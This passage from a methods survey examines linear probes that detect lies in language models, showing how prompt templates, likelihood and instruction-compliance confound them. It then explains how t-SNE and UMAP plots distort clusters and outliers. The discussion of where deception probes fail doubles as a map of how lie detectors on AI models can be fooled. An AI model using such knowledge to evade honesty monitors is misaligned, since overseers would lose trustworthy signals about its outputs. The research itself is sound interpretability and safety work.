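A transfer test can also be too easy to pass. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to distinguish lies from honest answers, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations.

Every lie came after the same request to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came after a short, direct question. A probe that detected the request, or just the length of the prompt, would also have scored 1.000 in all six tests, so the result doesn't establish that the model represents deception in the same way whatever the subject. Nyoma acknowledges this and recommends testing the probe on lies that the model produces in response to a different kind of prompt.

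A test can rule out only the spurious features that it varies. When the subject changed, the template still perfectly predicted which statements were lies. Even with 100 subjects and 9,900 combinations of training and test subject, a probe could score perfectly on every combination even if the representation contained nothing about deception except the template. A control task with random labels would not reveal the problem either, because the probe has not memorised anything.

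Nyoma also reports tests between model families, using representations that the method makes comparable across models. The average AUROC was 0.933 when only the family changed, and 0.821 when the way of eliciting the lies changed as well. Although lower, the second figure is stronger evidence that lies share something than six perfect scores with one template. The direct remedy is to collect honest answers that follow the fiction template and lies that follow direct questions, so that the template is no longer linked to lying.

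### Honest and false answers after the same prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used a design of this kind. They asked three language models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers, which a person checked. The prompt alone revealed which answers were false, as in Nyoma's data. The researchers therefore also placed both answers, the true one and the false one, after the character's prompt.

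They also built three tests that reversed other correlations:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the text made the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt described a character who privately held a false belief, without asking the model to express it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for an answer in square brackets. The true answer to "What is 7 + 6?" was "(13)", which broke the rule, and the false one was "[11]", which followed it.

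The table shows the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0 means the probe ranked every false answer above every true one.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, including negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
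| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Facts, negations and forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first four probes look similar when the prompts differ, but two of them fall below chance when the prompt is the same. All four do worse than chance on the compliance test, which suggests that they partly detect whether an answer follows instructions, as honest answers usually do in ordinary training data.

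The last row shows results for von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data resembled those of the first probe, but also included questions where the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The researchers labelled true answers as true even when the prompt had asked for false ones. The perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, because this training was meant to separate truth from likelihood and compliance. The score of 0.976 with the same prompt is more informative, because the probe had not been trained on these characters.

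The three tests do not cover every spurious feature. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored near-perfectly on all three but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same prompt. The probe must have responded to some spurious feature that none of the tests varied.

### Whether a general truth direction exists

Some researchers think language models have a single direction for truth, whatever the topic or format. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements about numbers also worked on statements about Spanish words, which supports this view for large models and simple statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way such a direction could arise. In its artificial training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones,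 so encoding whether the text so far was true helped a small one-layer model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction.

Others argue that models encode several distinct notions of truth. They cite probes that failed to transfer, such as those Levinstein and Herrmann tested, and studies in which the probe directions for different tasks were almost at right angles.

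*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both views can be right, because general and specific directions can coexist. It covers five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The same probes failed almost completely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

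They also question the evidence from right angles. The usual cosine between two probes' weights counts every direction equally, including those in which the representations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead calculate

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the two numbers in the representation are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, so the probes seem to be opposites, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it explains transfer better than it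 forecasts it.

The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems. Suppose a model represents factual statements as (t, 0) and sycophantic answers as (0, t), with no feature in common. A probe trained on either kind performs at chance on the other, but a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both perfectly. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. It would be better to train a probe on all kinds of truth except one and test it on the one left out.

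The definition of truth also affects the answer. In one dataset, Ying and colleagues ask the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they label a true statement as a lie because it goes against what the user expects. Von Klinski and colleagues label such cases by the facts instead. A perfect detector of factual truth would score 0 under the first convention and 1 under the second. The jointly trained probe succeeded on both the pretend-dishonesty dataset and the factual ones, so it cannot have been detecting factual truth alone.

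Interventions give some support to the domain-specific directions. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered factual questions, and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. On average, domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, and the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which may be why it did not help.

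## t-SNE plots checked against the original distances

Probes and silhouette scores test only for features that researchers have thought to label. A plot of the representations may reveal features that nobody was looking for, so papers on neural networks often include one, usually made with t-SNE or the similar method UMAP. These methods keep near neighbours together but preserve longer distances less accurately, so their plots can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, miss real clusters and hide outliers.

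### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, first converts distances into probabilities. For each input i, it calculates how likely i would be to pick each other input j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²).

Here d_ij is the distance between the representations of i and j, and the sum runs over every input k other than i. The width σ_i determines how quickly the probability falls with distance.

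Researchers do not set the widths directly. They choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each input should have, and the algorithm finds the widths that produce it. Formally, perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. If i picks among 30 inputs with equal probability, for instance, the perplexity is 30. Typical values are between 5 and 50. The algorithm then combines the two directions for each pair, with n as the number of inputs:

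p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

The corresponding probability in the plot depends on D_ij, the distance between the two points on the page:

q_ij = (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + D_kl²)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all pairs. This function has heavier tails than the Gaussian function in the first formula, which means that it falls more slowly at long distances. The reason for the difference is that a page has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from each other, but on a page only three can. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian for the plot as well, and it crowded the points together in the centre.

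With that Gaussian, a pair's similarity falls to 1% of its maximum at a distance of about 2.1. With the heavy-tailed function, the distance is about 10, so inputs that differ only moderately can end up far apart in the plot. Some of the white space between clusters therefore comes from the method rather than the data.

Finally, the algorithm places the points at random and moves them in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

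KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

The divergence penalises separating near neighbours much more than placing distant inputs side by side. If p_ij is 0.01 and q_ij is 0.0001, two near neighbours are far apart in the plot, and the pair adds 0.046 to the total. If the values are swapped, two distant inputs are close together in the plot, and the pair's own term is only −0.0005. This error raises the total only because it leaves less probability for other pairs.

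UMAP also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. According to de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, it differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger attraction, which makes clusters more compact and pronounced. Another difference, described by Draganov and Dohn (2024) in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, is that t-SNE treats all pairs as one probability distribution, while UMAP gives each pair its own yes-or-no probability. To save time, UMAP also attracts only nearest neighbours and repels only a random sample of pairs. These shortcuts change what the algorithm minimises, and researchers took several years to work out the actual objective. One of the papers that did so, *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), offers no guarantee that UMAP's plots are faithful and advises readers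 to validate any finding from them experimentally.

### When clusters are sure to appear

In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that each cluster in a t-SNE plot shrinks exponentially fast towards a small ball during early exaggeration, an initial phase in which the algorithm multiplies every p_ij by a constant to strengthen the attraction. They argued, but did not prove, that two clusters are extremely unlikely to end up in the same place if the starting positions are random.

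*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proves that the clusters stay apart under two conditions. Let b be a typical squared distance within a cluster, and let γ be a small number that describes how much these distances vary.

- **Round clusters.** All squared distances within the cluster are at least b / (1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b.
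- **Separation.** Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' values of b.

With 1,000 inputs and γ = 0.1, points in different clusters need to be only about 1.3 times as far apart as points in the same cluster. In the resulting plot, the distance between any two points in a cluster is at most half the distance from either one to any point outside the cluster.

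These guarantees cover a narrow range of cases. The exaggeration factor in the proofs grows with the number of inputs, while standard software uses 12. Linderman and Steinerberger's conditions do hold at the standard settings for up to roughly 20,000 inputs. The proofs also describe the plot at the end of the early phase, and Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found that the final plot looked very different from that one in their own examples. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, point out that many simple datasets do not meet the conditions, and that t-SNE and UMAP can split a connected region into separate pieces.

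More importantly, the guarantees only show that certain clusters in the data will appear in the plot, but a reader needs to know whether the clusters in the plot exist in the data.

### The same plot from very different distances

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that a plot cannot reveal how well separated the original clusters are. Their proof uses the fact that t-SNE's output does not change if we add a constant C to every squared distance. The first formula becomes

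exp(−(d_ij² + C) / 2σ_i²) / Σ exp(−(d_ik² + C) / 2σ_i²).

The numerator and every term in the denominator now contain the factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. All the probabilities p(j|i), the perplexity and the widths σ_i therefore stay the same, so t-SNE draws an identical plot from the same starting positions.

Suppose there are two clusters, and any two points are 1 apart if they are in the same cluster and 10 apart if they are in different ones. The table shows the effect of adding 10,000 to every squared distance.

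| | Original data | After adding 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 100.005 |
| Distance between clusters | 10 | 100.499 |
| Silhouette score | 0.9 | 0.005 |

The t-SNE plot shows the same two clusters in both cases, although in the second case the original distances between clusters differ from those within clusters by only half a percent.

To construct such data, we can give every input an extra coordinate of its own, equal to √5,000 for that input and 0 for all others. This adds 10,000 to the squared distance between any two inputs, 5,000 from each of their extra coordinates. The original coordinates are unchanged, so a linear probe for the cluster would still work on new inputs. The t-SNE plot therefore correctly shows that the clusters are distinguishable, but it overstates the gap between them. The silhouette score reflects the gap accurately, though readers might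 wrongly conclude from it that the clusters have disappeared.

Bergam and colleagues proved that every dataset has "impostors", which are other datasets with the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but a silhouette score as close to zero as we like. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original's, but the clusters in the data were much less separated. The UMAP plots of the two datasets also looked similar, although the clusters changed position.

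Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, and the output then does change when a constant is added to every squared distance. But in tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores. They also acknowledge that ignoring a constant can be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can sometimes show clusters that the noise would otherwise hide.

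Conversely, almost identical data can produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. t-SNE drew very different shapes depending on the changes. They proved that any plot t-SNE can produce, including one with perfectly separated clusters, can come from data with distances this close to equal. High-dimensional data often have nearly equal distances, because distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows.

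### Missed clusters and lost outliers

Adding a single point to a dataset can make clusters disappear from its t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot hardly changed. The same happened with 5,000 points.

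The attack works because the centre of a high-dimensional cluster is closer to the cluster's points than the points are to each other. With 2,000 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster are about √4,000, or 63, apart, but each is only about √2,000, or 45, from the centre. When the two clusters' centres are fairly close, a point between them becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the data. Much of the probability that t-SNE would otherwise assign to pairs within each cluster then goes to pairs that include this point, so the clusters are held together less strongly. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

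The effect also occurred with a language model's representations. Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa to represent 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed for the attack roughly halved the silhouette score by topic in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not disrupt the clusters.

t-SNE is so tolerant of outliers because it hides them. The formula for p_ij gives every input at least 1/2n of the total probability, however far it is from the rest. van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula deliberately, since an outlier would otherwise have almost no effect on the divergence and could end up anywhere. As a result, however, the algorithm has to place each outlier fairly close to some other points.

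Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by finding the widest gap between two parallel planes that separate it from the other points, then dividing that gap by the diameter of the other points. They proved that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE plot with many points, even if it is 1,000 in the data. In practice, the ratio in the plot was rarely above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart.

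Li and Mossel found a more basic problem with the objective. If all inputs are equally far apart, the p_ij are all equal, and the divergence is lowest when the q_ij are equal too. With more than three points on a page, the q_ij can all be equal only if the points coincide. They proved a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, showing that the plot with the lowest divergence puts nearly all of them in a tiny area. Real plots seldom look like this, perhaps because the algorithm stops at a suboptimal arrangement. A plot with a lower divergence is therefore not always more informative.

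### How well people read plots of neural networks

Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to plot a network's representations. These articles typically treat separate clusters in the plot as evidence that the network has learned the right features. To test this assumption, Draganov and Dohn trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and plotted the representations in its last convolutional layer at four stages of training. The network's accuracy was over 90% at three stages and 72% at the other.

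They showed the plots to colleagues and asked which stage was the poor one. About half of the answers were right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test was informal, and the number of colleagues is not given. It also assumes that the less accurate network had a worse representation. The Waterbirds experiments showed that a network with a good representation can still perform badly because of its last layer. The plots may therefore have looked alike partly because the representations were alike. A linear probe at each stage would have shown whether they were.

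Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, compared t-SNE plots with probes. The probes were small neural networks trained on sentence representations from language models, including BERT, to detect properties such as whether a sentence was complex. Some probes were accurate and outperformed a baseline that used only word frequencies, even though the t-SNE plot showed no separate clusters. The complex sentences were much longer than the simple ones, averaging 25 words compared with 14, so the probe may have detected length. Either way, the representations contained information distinguishing the two classes that the plot did not show.

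Bhattacharya and colleagues also produced clusters by selecting the data. A probe on one of BERT's layers distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with only 58% accuracy, below the word-frequency baseline of 66%, and the t-SNE plot showed no clusters. They then found the two most distant sentences from opposite classes. From each class, they kept the sentences closest to their own class's example or furthest from the other one. A new plot of this half of the data showed two clear clusters. The selected sentences really were further apart, so this is not strictly a t-SNE error, but readers cannot detect the selection from the plot. They recommend training a probe before looking for clusters.

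Few larger studies have examined how people use these plots. In the ones that de Bodt and colleagues review, people tended to ignore what each method optimises and to prefer plots in which the classes look well separated. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers often used plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, sometimes in ways that could lead to spurious conclusions.

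### Measuring how faithful a plot is

Several scores compare a plot with the original data. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are points that are close together in the plot but not in the original space. For a neighbourhood of k points, it is

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ (r(i, j) − k).

The sum covers every case in which j is one of i's k nearest neighbours in the plot but not in the original space. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is i's nearest neighbour in the original space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Suppose a plot has 100 points, k is 10, and each point has one false neighbour with an original rank of 60. The sum is 100 × 50 = 5,000, and trustworthiness is 0.94. A companion score, continuity, reverses the roles of the two spaces and so penalises neighbours that the plot has separated.

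De Bodt and colleagues used two simpler measures on four datasets of text, cells and human genomes. t-SNE preserved the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, had the highest correlation between distances in the plot and in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether a score is good enough, because the best possible score for a two-dimensional plot of the data is usually unknown.

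None of these measures would detect the impostor data. Adding a constant to every squared distance does not change their order, so trustworthiness, continuity and the share of preserved neighbours stay the same. In the example with two clusters, even the correlation between distances stays the same, because the distances take only two values both before and after the change. A plot can therefore score well on all these measures and still greatly exaggerate the gap between clusters. The silhouette score in the original space shows the difference.

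Saidi and colleagues address a different error, the splitting of connected data. They link each input to its nearest neighbours and calculate the curvature of each link, which is strongly negative when the link is a bottleneck between two otherwise separate groups. Distances that avoid these bottlenecks can then help researchers find where an existing plot has split a continuous region.

### Using plots to find hypotheses

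De Bodt and colleagues defend two-dimensional plots as a way to explore data. They compare the plots to microscopes, which can reveal something unexpected that researchers then have to test by other means, such as the linear probe used for the subclasses in the Coarse CIFAR-10 plots. In their own work, plots of a collection of abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers, and such plots have also helped researchers find duplicated samples, incorrect labels and batch effects. De Bodt and colleagues point out that clustering algorithms involve subjective choices and can distort data even more than these plots do, yet attract less criticism.

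Drawing several plots with different perplexities and random seeds helps identify artefacts. At a very low perplexity, random variation can break one cluster into many clumps. Different starting positions can also produce different plots because the objective has many critical points, as *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) discusses. A cluster that appears in only one plot is probably an artefact, but even one that appears in every plot may be poorly separated in the original data, because an impostor dataset gives the same plots as the original at every perplexity.

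Researchers studying a spurious feature should colour one copy of the plot by class and another by that feature. A plot of Waterbirds coloured only by bird might show two unexplained clumps of waterbirds, and colouring by background would show whether they correspond to land and water. The order in which the points are drawn also matters, since the few waterbirds on land could easily be hidden under other points. De Bodt and colleagues suggest drawing larger groups first or randomising the order.

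Even then, the distances between clumps are not meaningful. In the earlier example (y, 3s), t-SNE would normally draw four clumps, one for each combination of bird and background, but the plot would not reliably show that changing the background moves a point three times as far as changing the bird. If the colours for the two backgrounds overlap instead, this is only weak evidence that the network has removed the background, as with the domain-adaptation plots described earlier.

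Researchers should calculate silhouettes, clusters and probe accuracy from the original representations, not from positions in the plot. After INLP, for example, clusters in a t-SNE plot of word vectors no longer matched gender, but a non-linear probe could still recover gender from the full vectors. If outliers matter, adding a PCA plot is useful, although points that overlap in its first two components may be far apart in later ones.
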